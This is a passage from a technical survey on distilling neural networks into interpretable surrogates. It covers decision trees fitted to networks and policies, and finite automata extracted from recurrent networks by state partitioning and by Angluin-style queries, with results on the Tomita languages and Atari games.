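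The tree for simplified Pong scored perfectly in ordinary play, but the first attempt to prove that it never loses failed. The checking software found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers traced this to a bad action in one region and added a node at the top of the tree to correct it. Lengthening the paddle slightly also fixed the problem. After either change, the software proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a minimum.

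These proofs are narrow. The cart proof covers only ten steps and replaces the true equations of motion with linear ones. The researchers also wanted to prove that the pole settles into an upright position, but neither the tree nor the network had that property. They got a tree with that property by copying a conventional controller instead of the network.

A tree that software can check may still be too large for people to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always look up the rules behind a VIPER tree's action but can't work through a deep tree themselves. Some of that size may be unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER does not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

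### Soft decision trees

The trees built by TREPAN and VIPER test named features, which works badly for images because a single pixel means very little. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) use the whole image in each test. Each branching point has a weight for every pixel and passes the weighted sum of the pixels through a sigmoid to get the probability of going right. Each endpoint holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree's prediction comes from the endpoint with the most probable path.

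The size of the tree is fixed in advance, and training adjusts all the weights together, as in a network. The targets combine the correct labels with the network's predicted probabilities, which contain more information than a label alone. For a badly written 3, for example, the network might give 70% to "3" and 25% to "8", which reflects the similarity between the two digits.

| Task | Tree trained on the data | Tree trained with the network | Network |
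|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcome of Connect Four games | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Letter recognition | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (committee) |

Training on the network's answers closed about half of the accuracy gap on digits but only a sixth on letters. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the accuracies put limits on it. If each tree was tested on the same examples as the model it was fitted to, the digit tree disagreed with its network on between 2.5% and 4% of them, and the letter tree with its committee on between 15% and 23%. That is too many for the letter tree to be a good description of the committee.

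To explain one answer from the digit tree, we look at up to eight sets of pixel weights, which can be displayed as images. Some are easy to interpret. In a smaller digit tree, one branching point separates 3s from 8s based on whether there is ink in the two places where the ends of a 3 would join to make an 8. But a tree of depth eight has 255 branching points with 784 weights each, or about 200,000 weights, so reading the whole tree is hardly easier than reading a network.

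### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the network on every input would make the network unnecessary. A surrogate that matches on 90% of inputs misdescribes the network on the other 10%, and she argues that people who can't trust the explanation can't trust the network either. She recommends training an interpretable model from the start.

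A surrogate can match its network everywhere, as the exact trees for ReLU networks do, but those trees are unreadable. The objection that a surrogate must sometimes be wrong therefore still applies to most surrogates that people could use. TREPAN's promoter tree disagrees with its network on about one test example in nine. Running both models on an input shows whether they disagree on it.

One reply is that making the network unnecessary is a good outcome, and Zhou argued that fidelity doesn't matter in this case. VIPER's trees score as highly as the networks on its three smallest tasks, while the half-cheetah tree earns about 4% less reward. TREPAN's trees lose between one and three percentage points of accuracy, which may be acceptable in some uses. The loss is much larger for images, where the soft tree makes about four times as many errors on digits as the network.

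In these experiments, trees learned without a network usually did worse than trees extracted from one. C4.5 fell short of TREPAN on all six tasks, and an earlier method for learning tree policies directly scored 104 out of 200 on the cart task, even after 200,000 practice runs. However, the experiments tested only particular learning algorithms, so Rudin could still answer that a better one might produce an equally good tree without a network.

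Another reply, with weaker evidence behind it, is that a surrogate can help people check a network that stays in use. The simplified Pong tree had a fault that the original network did not, so an inspector who relied on the tree would have wrongly attributed that fault to the network. Missing a fault that the network does have is more dangerous. The repaired tree provably never loses, but that proof does not cover the network, which could still have faults. A tree can usefully suggest inputs to test, but the tests have to be run on the network itself.

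I therefore think Rudin's objection holds when people use a surrogate to justify a network's decisions, but it has little force when the surrogate replaces the network.

### Same answers, different method

Even where a tree and a network give the same answers, those answers may depend on different features of the input. Suppose that fever and a fast pulse always occur together in the patient data. The network might use only pulse and the tree only fever, and their answers would match for every patient in the test set. Their answers would differ for a patient whose medicine lowers the fever but not the pulse.

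TREPAN generates inputs one feature at a time, which would reveal this difference because some of the generated patients would have a fast pulse and no fever. But this also produces the unrealistic inputs that lowered fidelity on the telephone task. A method that uses only realistic inputs can score higher on the test set while revealing less about which features the network uses.

In some of these experiments, the tree must use a different method from the network. The Atari Pong network works from images, while its tree is given the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. The tree therefore contains nothing about how the network finds the ball. Frosst and Hinton say that their tree "works in a completely different way" from the network. They chose it because it makes a sequence of decisions about the input, whereas a network builds layers of features that are hard to interpret.

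*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that uses a network's internal values to extract a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known algorithms that learn trees from data or queries. The algorithm relies on those values representing the tree's paths in a simple, linear form. When they do, the extracted tree would correspond to something the network computes.

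## Finite automata found by dividing up a recurrent network's states

To describe a recurrent network as a DFA, we must reduce its state vector, which can take infinitely many values, to a short list of states. This can work because trained networks often use only small parts of the available space. According to Omlin and Giles's *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Cleeremans and colleagues concluded in 1989 that a network's state vectors represent the symbols it has read so far, and that clusters of these vectors can represent the states of the automaton that generated the training strings. Giles and colleagues extracted complete DFAs from recurrent networks in 1992.

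If two strings leave a network with almost the same state vector, the network will probably process any later input in almost the same way, so the two strings can share a DFA state. Extracting a DFA then requires a good partition, which divides the space of state vectors into regions that can each serve as one DFA state.

### Omlin and Giles's algorithm

Omlin and Giles use a fixed grid. Their networks have state units with outputs between 0 and 1, and a network accepts a string if one particular unit is above 0.5 at the end. The algorithm has six steps:

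1. Divide the range of each unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this gives q to the power of N cells.
2. Find the cell that contains the network's starting vector. This cell is the first state of the DFA.
3. Run the network from that vector on each possible symbol and record which cells the new vectors fall in. A cell that the search has not visited before becomes a new state, and the vector that first reached it represents it from then on.
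4. Do the same for each new state, in order of discovery, until no new cells turn up.
5. Minimise the DFA. A standard algorithm merges all states that give the same verdicts whatever symbols follow, which leaves the smallest DFA for the same language.
6. Start with q = 2 and raise it by one each time, until the DFA classifies every training string correctly.

One example is a small parity network with two state units. The first unit's value, p, records whether the number of 1s so far is even, and the network accepts if p is above 0.5. On reading a 0, p becomes σ(8p − 4), where σ is the sigmoid function, and on reading a 1 it becomes σ(4 − 8p). The second unit records the last symbol, which parity doesn't require. Its value is 0.05 after a 0 and 0.95 after a 1. The starting vector is (0.90, 0.10).

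With q = 2 there are four cells. From the start, a 0 leads to (0.96, 0.05), which is in the same cell, and a 1 leads to (0.04, 0.95), which is in a new one. Continuing in this way gives the following table:

| Cell | First vector to reach it | Next cell on 0 | Next cell on 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | (0.90, 0.10) | A | B | accept |
| B | (0.04, 0.95) | C | D | reject |
| C | (0.02, 0.05) | C | D | reject |
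| D | (0.98, 0.95) | A | B | accept |

A and D have the same verdict and the same next cells, and so do B and C. Minimising merges each pair, which gives the two-state parity machine from the start of the report. The information about the last symbol disappears because it never affects a verdict.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. With q = 2, eight units give 2⁸ = 256 cells, and 50 units give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Omlin and Giles argue that the method is still practical because the search visits only the cells the network reaches. In the parity network, for example, q = 3 gives nine cells, but the search still reaches only four. However, the grid lines are in fixed places, whatever the network has learned. If the vectors for a single state are close to 0.5 on ten units, the lines can scatter them over as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, even with q = 2, the coarsest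 grid possible. The next section describes a test of this method on larger networks.

### Better than the network

Several values of q often produce different DFAs that all classify the training strings correctly. Omlin and Giles wanted to know which to trust. They generated a random ten-state DFA, labelled strings with it, and trained 25 networks on each of five training sets. The networks had eight state units and were "second-order", meaning they in effect have a separate set of weights for each input symbol. The table gives average error rates for four of these sets.

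| Training strings | Length of test strings | Networks | Smallest consistent DFAs | Other consistent DFAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | 1 to 15 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 1 to 15 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 38.63% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 1 to 15 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 38.54% |
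| 50 | 1,000 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The smallest consistent DFAs, which came from the lowest values of q, did best when the networks had learned the language reasonably well. With 100 training strings, the networks did equally well on short strings, and with 50, the other DFAs were slightly but not significantly better. Omlin and Giles's statement that the smallest consistent DFAs "always" beat the networks and the other DFAs is therefore wrong for these smaller training sets.

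These figures measure accuracy, since they compare the DFAs with the original language, but they also bear on fidelity. On strings of 1,000 symbols, networks trained on the largest set were wrong 4.59% of the time, while the smallest DFAs extracted from them made almost no errors, so the two must have disagreed on more than 4.5% of the strings. Omlin and Giles explain that a network's representation of the states becomes less stable as strings get longer. A DFA doesn't have this problem because it is always exactly in one of its states. This makes the extracted DFA more reliable than the network, but also a worse description of what the network does on long strings.

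### The Tomita languages

Later researchers mostly tested their methods on seven languages that Tomita published in 1982, all over the symbols 0 and 1. The last column of the table gives the number of states in the smallest DFA for each language, including any state from which the machine can never accept.

| Language | Strings it accepts | Accepted example | Rejected example | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
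| 1 | Only 1s | 111 | 110 | 2 |
| 2 | Repetitions of 10 | 1010 | 110 | 3 |
| 3 | No odd run of 1s directly followed by an odd run of 0s | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | No 000 anywhere | 1001 | 1000 | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 0110 | 011 | 4 |
| 6 | The number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of 3 | 111 | 110 | 3 |
| 7 | Some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | 0101 | 1010 | 5 |

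The correct DFA is known for each language, so anyone can check whether a method has found it. But scores on random strings can mislead. Languages 1 and 2 each accept only one of the 1,024 strings with ten symbols, so a DFA that rejects everything would classify more than 99.9% of those strings correctly. Language 5 is much harder to get right by luck. In a string of even length, changing any one symbol switches both counts between even and odd, which always changes whether the string is accepted.

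### Partitions that follow the data

A clustering algorithm can put the regions where the state vectors are. The most common choice is k-means, which places K centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This gives K regions, however many units the network has.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) extracted automata from second-order networks that had learned the Tomita languages. They ran strings through each network, clustered the state vectors with k-means, and counted how often each symbol led from one cluster to another. For each cluster and symbol they kept only the most frequent transition, then minimised the resulting automaton. They trained ten networks per language, each with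 a different random starting vector, and tried every number of clusters from 3 to 15. The share of these 130 attempts per language that gave a DFA with no errors on the test strings ranged from 50% for language 3 to 100% for language 1, with an average of 75%.

Many of the failures came from values of K that were too small. Three clusters, for example, can't supply the five states that language 3 requires. The networks were also never trained on strings shorter than three symbols, so the extracted DFAs for languages 3, 4 and 7 had one or two extra states. These states accurately reflect the gap in training, but a comparison with the textbook DFA would count them as mistakes.

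Keeping only the most frequent transition can also hide a badly drawn cluster. If an input of 1 takes 60% of the vectors in a cluster to one place and 40% to another, the cluster is probably not a single state, but the finished DFA includes only the first transition.

Clustering after training also assumes that the network's states form clusters, but ordinary training doesn't require them to. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, therefore built the clustering into the network. Their system, DOLCE, treats each state vector as one of a limited set of true states plus some noise. After every symbol, it replaces the vector with an average of the true states, weighted by how likely each is to have produced that vector. As the network's errors fall, DOLCE assumes less noise, so the average moves towards the most likely state.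 A penalty on the number of states in use removes those that the task doesn't need.

Das and Mozer trained DOLCE on 50 to 150 strings per Tomita language (with a different definition of language 5) and tested it on 3,000 others. It made fewer errors than an ordinary network, a network with clustering added after training, and a network that rounded its state vectors throughout training. But DOLCE is a way of training a network to resemble an automaton, so it can't describe a network that is already trained.

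### Merging and splitting states

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, don't choose the number of states in advance. They start with a tree that has a state for every prefix of the sample strings. For the strings 0, 10 and 11, the tree has states for the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. Each state records the network's output and state vector at that point.

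The program merges two states if they have the same verdict and their vectors point in almost the same direction. In a parity network whose vectors depend only on parity, the states for the empty string, 0 and 11 merge into one state, and those for 1 and 10 merge into another. The transitions between them form loops, so the resulting two-state parity machine handles strings of any length, even though the longest sample had two symbols. A final minimisation removes any remaining duplicate states.

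With 300 sample strings per language, the method found the correct DFA for Tomita languages 1 to 6 every time and for language 7 in three runs out of five. Merrill and Tsilivis also noticed that the correct DFA was easier to extract if they kept training a network after it had stopped making errors. For one network trained on language 6, extraction needed far fewer samples after 20 passes through the training data than after two, although the network's accuracy was perfect at both points. The extra training seemed to move vectors that represented the same state closer together.

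CrySSMEx starts from the opposite end, with a single state that covers the whole space. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, describe a version of it that repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a set of sample inputs and record how often each state leads to each output and each next state.
2. Find the ambiguous states, where the output or the next state is not always the same.
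3. Split each of these by learning a boundary between the vectors that behave differently.
4. Merge any states that the samples give no reason to keep apart.
5. Stop when no ambiguity remains.

CrySSMEx therefore divides the space only where the network's behaviour requires it, so the number of units matters much less than it does for a grid. Jacobsson and colleagues applied it to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The weights among those units were random and fixed, and training changed only the later layers. The samples were 200 such sentences, on which the network made no grammatical mistakes.

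After the first round of splitting, the machine had five states, one for each possible prediction by the network: a noun, a singular verb, a plural verb, "that", or the end of the sentence. It could not yet match verbs to nouns, because after "that" it moved to a singular or a plural verb with fixed probabilities, whichever noun had come before. The second machine had seven states, including two for predicting "that", which was a first step towards keeping track of whether the noun was singular or plural.

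The early machines are a rough summary that later rounds refine, which is useful when the final machine is large. But the finished machine is free of ambiguity only on the sample inputs. The merging rule can also fail when data are scarce, because a state that the samples never leave looks compatible with every other state. Jacobsson and colleagues acknowledge that such a state could cause all the states to merge into one, though this did not happen in their experiments.

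### Does the type of network matter?

In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied k-means to five types of network: second-order networks, simple (Elman) networks, multiplicative-integration networks (which approximate second-order ones), LSTMs and GRUs. LSTMs and GRUs are widely used and have gates, units that control how much of the old state to keep at each step. The networks for each language had roughly the same number of weights, and all classified their training strings perfectly. The researchers again made 130 attempts for each combination of network and language.

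Every type of network did well on language 1. On the other easier languages, most types produced a fully correct DFA in fewer than half of the attempts. Simple networks did so only about 10% of the time on language 2, even though the average accuracy of their DFAs was close to 100%. On languages 5 and 6, LSTMs, GRUs and simple networks never produced a correct DFA, but second-order networks did. Multiplicative networks succeeded on language 6, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they also succeeded on language 5.

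Wang and colleagues suggest that gates can distinguish states whose vectors lie close together, whereas k-means uses only distance. That may be part of the explanation, but other experiments have extracted correct DFAs from these types of network. Koul and colleagues recovered the exact four-state DFA for language 5 from a GRU by another method. Merrill and Tsilivis recovered correct DFAs for languages 1 to 6 from simple networks using k-means, although it failed on language 7. They trained networks with 100 state units on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols each, giving the correct verdict after every symbol. Wang and colleagues used strings of at most 16 symbols and gave the verdict only at the end. The amount and kind of training may therefore matter as much as the type of network.

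### Networks that play games

A network that plays a video game receives images instead of symbols and chooses actions instead of accepting or rejecting. Its natural description is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has an action attached. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract one in four steps:

1. Train a small network to compress the state vector into a short code and then reconstruct it. Each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1. A second small network does the same for the features of the image.
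2. Insert both into the original network, so that its memory and its view of the screen must pass through the codes.
3. If performance drops, retrain the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Play the game, record every code and every transition between codes, and minimise the resulting machine.

After the second step, the network has finitely many states, so the automaton describes it exactly in the situations already encountered. The approximation comes from replacing the original network with this modified one.

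On the Tomita languages, the method found the smallest DFA for every language except 6, where the network itself was only 99% accurate and the machines had 11 or 12 states instead of three. Language 5 needed a code of 16 units. With eight units, the machine had 115 states and was right on 96% of strings. The six Atari games gave these results, with ranges over four code sizes:

| Game | Original network's score | Score with codes | States before minimising | States after | Distinct observations after |
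|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the codes reproduced badly. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board, but the network with codes never pressed it and ran out of time.

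In the smallest Pong machine, the next state depends only on the current observation, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the network does not use its memory. The Bowling machine has only one kind of observation, so the network ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of moves, which is hard to notice by watching it play.

In a follow-up, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that the minimised machines can mislead, because minimising had merged screens that look completely different to a person and made the states hard to interpret. They instead started from the machines before minimising and simplified them only in ways that kept every branching point, where the next state depends on what the network sees.

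One of their Pong machines had 383 states, each with a single successor, so the network could win by playing a fixed sequence of moves. The minimised machine had made it look as if each move depended on the current screen. Both descriptions fit the recorded games perfectly because the researchers used deterministic versions, which unfold the same way every time, so the current screen and the number of steps so far contain the same information. Neither machine shows what the network would do if the ball arrived from an unexpected direction.

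Danesh and colleagues then removed all but one branch at every branching point. The score did not fall in any of the seven Atari games they studied. One Space Invaders machine had 102 branching points and scored 1,820 with or without them. In control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, however, some branches mattered, and the researchers could make sense of them.

### Kolen's objection

All these methods assume that the network will behave similarly from nearby state vectors. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that this assumption can be false, and that the extracted automaton is then an illusion.

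One of his examples is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and drops any whole-number part. An observer sees only whether it is in the bottom, middle or top third of the range. The sequences starting from 0.300 and 0.301 look identical to the observer for the first eight values. The ninth value is 0.800 in the first sequence, which is in the top third, and 0.056 in the second, which is in the bottom third. The gap between the sequences doubles at each step, so a smaller starting gap only delays the point at which the observer sees a difference.

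Kolen showed that a recurrent network can behave in the same way. His network had three state units, no input, and an output of A or B that depended on one of the units. He started it from 1,000 vectors, all within 0.01 of a central point. After seven steps some gave A and others B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region the network uses. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. By that definition, no cell in a grid over this network's state space would count as a single state, however small the cell.

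Existing methods would give little warning of this. Omlin and Giles's algorithm follows one vector per cell and never checks the others. Keeping only the most frequent transition, as Wang and colleagues do, discards the evidence that vectors in the same cell have moved to different cells. CrySSMEx detects such ambiguities, but on a network like Kolen's it might have to keep splitting states as long as new samples arrive.

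Kolen also argues that the observer's way of measuring can create the apparent states. In one example, an observer notes at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right or the left. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two lengths differ by at most one. The sequences from wheels of many different speeds form a language that no DFA can recognise, because checking that the runs match requires counting without limit. An observer who divides the circle into three parts gets a language from a more complex class. The motion is the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from the observer.

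This second argument is weaker against a network that accepts or rejects strings. The network's output unit determines which strings it accepts, however a researcher partitions its states, so the partition affects only how well the DFA describes that fixed set. The argument does apply to claims that a DFA's states are the network's "real" internal states. Danesh and colleagues' two accounts of Pong are a practical example.

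The first argument is more serious. Kolen himself allowed an exception when a researcher uses the network only to obtain a DFA and then discards the network, because its internal behaviour doesn't matter in that case.

### When a network really is an automaton

Wang and colleagues presented their 2017 experiment as an answer to Kolen, because k-means worked reliably whatever random starting vector they used. But they trained a separate network for each starting vector, so the experiment shows that training works with different starting vectors. It does not settle Kolen's question of whether nearby vectors in a trained network drift apart.

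*Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995, revised 1996) reports Casey's 1996 proof that if a network robustly performs the computation of a finite automaton, the grid method will recover that automaton once the grid is fine enough. "Robustly" means the network still works as the automaton when small errors disturb its state vector. Kolen's network doesn't meet this condition, because a tiny disturbance eventually changes its output.

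Maass and Orponen proved that if even slight random noise affects a network's units, and the network must still answer reliably, it can recognise only languages that some DFA can recognise. A DFA is therefore a valid form of description for a network that has to work on noisy hardware. But the DFA can still be too large to find or read, and networks that run on digital computers have only tiny rounding errors.

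Blair and Pollack devised a practical test for whether a particular network qualifies, which neither theorem provides. The test starts with two regions, the vectors the network accepts and those it rejects. It then repeatedly splits any region whose vectors go to different regions on the same symbol. If it reaches a point where all the vectors in each region go to the same region on any given symbol, the resulting DFA matches the network on every string.

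The parity network from earlier passes immediately, and its two regions never need splitting. A 0 always keeps p on the same side of 0.5, and a 1 always moves it to the other side. Small differences between vectors never change which side p is on, so the two-state DFA is exact.

For trained networks, Blair and Pollack had to approximate the regions with a grid of points, so their results are strong evidence and not proof. They compared a grid of 200 × 200 points with one of 500 × 500. If the DFA has the same size on both, the network probably behaves as a finite automaton. If the DFA keeps growing, the network's language is probably one that no DFA can recognise. They trained one small network, with two state units, on Tomita's original examples for each language:

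| Language and stage of training | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 |
| 4, when first learned | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 |
| 6, when first learned | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 |

Only the networks for languages 1 and 5 seemed to behave as finite automata when they had first learned their examples. The vectors of the network for language 5 had no visible clusters, but the finer grid still produced a seven-state DFA. The networks for languages 4 and 6 became finite automata with further training. For language 4, the change came between the 371st and 372nd passes through the data, when the weights moved by only 0.004. The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 had not become finite automata after 10,000 passes.

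So Kolen's worry was justified for several ordinary networks, even though a finite automaton with five states or fewer would have accounted for every string they had learned. Blair and Pollack conclude that a language can be simple for an automaton without being simple for a network. Their training sets were sparse, and they suggest that more comprehensive ones might make networks less likely to behave this way.

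The test is practical only for very small networks. A grid with 500 points per unit has 250,000 points for two units but about 4 × 10²¹ for eight. Blair and Pollack do not claim that the method is efficient for larger networks.

The reasons for confidence are weaker for larger networks. If the units of a simple network have outputs very close to −1 or 1, the network in effect has a finite number of states. Merrill and Tsilivis use this argument to justify their method, citing evidence that trained networks come close to meeting the condition. They also found that longer training makes extraction easier, which is consistent with Blair and Pollack's observation that two networks became finite automata. The objection does not apply to networks with discrete codes, such as those of Koul and colleagues, but these networks have to be altered to have such codes.

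Some networks learn to count, which a DFA can do only up to a fixed limit. Merrill and Tsilivis cite earlier work showing that LSTMs can learn to count, unlike simple networks and GRUs. An LSTM might check for equal numbers of 0s and 1s by raising one of its internal values on every 0 and lowering it on every 1. No DFA can do this check for strings of every length. A DFA with 41 states can track differences from −20 to 20, for example, but it will go wrong on some strings whose difference reaches 21. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting an automaton with a counter from such networks, and a later section covers methods that extract grammars from them.

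## Finite automata learned by asking the network questions

Most methods in the previous section first divide the state space and then build a DFA from the result, so a bad division gives a bad DFA. Another family of methods builds the DFA from the network's outputs on chosen strings. These methods keep the smallest DFA that fits the outputs so far, then look for a string that the DFA and the network classify differently.

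### Angluin's algorithm

The procedure comes from *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987). Its algorithm, L*, learns an unknown regular language (one that some DFA recognises) by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, L* asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes a DFA and asks whether that DFA is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must give a counterexample, a string that the DFA gets wrong.

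Learning a DFA is much easier when the learner can choose the questions. Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA for a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. With L*, the learner chooses the questions, and the running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row represents a string the learner has tried as a way of reaching a state, and each column represents a suffix. Each entry records whether the language contains the row's string followed by the column's suffix. Two strings with different rows must lead to different states, because some suffix is acceptable after one and not after the other. L* provisionally treats strings with identical rows as leading to the same state.

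The steps below follow *Learning Automata* (2024), a write-up adapted from Angluin's paper:

1. Start with the empty string as the only main row and the only column. For every main row, also fill in a row for that string plus each possible next symbol.
2. Check that each of these extended strings has the same row as some main string. If one doesn't, it leads to a new state, so make it a main row.
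3. Check that main strings with the same row still match after the same next symbol. If two of them don't, add a column for the suffix that separates them.
4. Once both checks succeed, build a DFA with one state for each distinct row and make an equivalence query.
5. If the teacher returns a counterexample, add it and all its prefixes as main rows and go back to step 2.

For example, Tomita's fourth language consists of the strings of 0s and 1s that never contain 000. The first table has answers only for the empty string, 0 and 1. All three are in the language, so L* proposes a one-state DFA that accepts every string. The teacher returns 000 as a counterexample.

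The strings 0, 00 and 000 now become main rows. So far 0 and 00 look the same, since both are accepted. But one more 0 turns them into 00, which is accepted, and 000, which is not. L* therefore adds a column for the suffix 0. This separates 00 from 0, but the empty string and 0 still look alike until L* adds a column for 00 in the same way. The main rows are now all different:

| String | With nothing added | With 0 added | With 00 added |
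|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

The extended strings 1, 01 and 001 have the same row as the empty string, and 0000 and 0001 have the same row as 000. The resulting DFA has four states, which record whether the string ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or already contains 000. It is correct, and L* found it with 19 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

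L* adds a state only when the answers require it, so the DFA it proposes never has more states than the smallest correct DFA. Every counterexample adds at least one state. L* therefore needs at most n equivalence queries to learn a language whose smallest DFA has n states.

### A recurrent network as the teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy because the network only has to process the string, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to compare. A correct DFA may not even exist. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that a network trained on a regular language may have learned one that isn't regular, even if it generalises well.

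Weiss and colleagues approximate the equivalence query by building a second description of the network, a partition of its state space. The partition is like Omlin and Giles's, except that it starts as a single region and splits only when necessary. If the DFA that L* proposes and the partition's DFA classify a string differently, running the network on that string shows which one is wrong.

The search starts from the network's initial state vector and tries every symbol, shortest strings first. For each region it enters, it notes which state the L* proposal has reached on the same string. It can run into two kinds of conflict:

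- The network and the L* proposal give different verdicts on the current string. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve its proposal.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the L* proposal. Because the proposal has no redundant states, there is a suffix that it accepts after one string and rejects after the other. The program runs the network on both strings with that suffix added. If the network contradicts the proposal on either, the program has found a counterexample. If the network agrees with the proposal on both, the two state vectors behave differently, so the program splits the region.

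Suppose L* has proposed the four-state DFA above and the partition still has only one region. The empty string and 0 both lead to that region but to different states of the DFA. The suffix 00 separates those states. A network that has learned the language accepts 00 and rejects 000, as the DFA predicts, so the partition is wrong and the region must be split.

To split a region, the program fits a support vector machine, a classifier that here draws a curved boundary with as much space as possible around one of the vectors. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud instead use flat boundaries (hyperplanes). Each ordinary split in Weiss and colleagues' method adds exactly one region, however many units the network has, so the method avoids the exponential growth of a fixed grid.

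A partition this coarse can also end the search too early. With one region and the first proposal, which accepts every string, the search would check the empty string, 0 and 1, find no conflict and stop. The user therefore supplies one accepted string and one rejected string, such as 000, and the program checks both against every proposal. The first split is also much finer than the others, because it cuts the region along the ten units on which the vectors differ most, giving up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions.

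### Real states, unproven match

For any two states in the extracted DFA, there are two strings, one leading to each state, that the network classified differently when the same suffix was added. The partition can't add a spurious state, because it is only used to choose which strings to test. A large DFA is therefore evidence that the network's behaviour is complicated, whereas a fixed grid may produce thousands of states only because of where its lines fall.

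This guarantee doesn't rule out a DFA with too few states. When the search finishes without a conflict, the L* proposal and the partition agree, but Weiss and colleagues state that this doesn't guarantee that the DFA matches the network. Both may be wrong because the search continues from only one vector per region and, as Kolen objected, other vectors in the region may behave differently later.

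The search may also fail to finish in a reasonable time, and for some networks the DFA grew beyond 30,000 states. Weiss and colleagues therefore set a time limit and return the last DFA that L* proposed. They always give L* the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often made the DFA much larger without improving it on other strings.

### Small languages and random automata

Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU with two layers of 100 units for each of the seven Tomita languages. Their method extracted the correct DFA from each network in under two seconds.

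They then generated random DFAs with ten states and three input symbols and trained networks of different sizes on them, three for each size. The table compares the method, limited to 30 seconds, with Omlin and Giles's grid at its coarsest setting, limited to 50 seconds. The grid search never finished, so its DFA could process only the strings whose path stayed within the cells the search had explored. The last column gives the share of such strings.

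| Units per layer (GRU) | States, L* method | Fidelity on strings of 1,000 symbols, L* method | States, grid | Ten-symbol strings covered, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11, 11, 155 | 99.93% | 4,582–4,598 | 15.7% |
| 100 | 10, 11, 11 | 99.93% | 3,192–3,203 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 10, 10, 10 | 99.90% | 1,209–1,226 | 0% |

Larger networks give smaller grid DFAs only because each step takes longer to compute, so the search gets less far. Given 1,000 seconds, the search often produced DFAs with over 60,000 states that still covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols. On the strings they did cover, they were often more than 99% accurate. This may be because the grid represents the state space well or, as Weiss and colleagues suggest, because almost every vector had a cell to itself. Even their smallest networks gave at least 2⁵⁰ cells.

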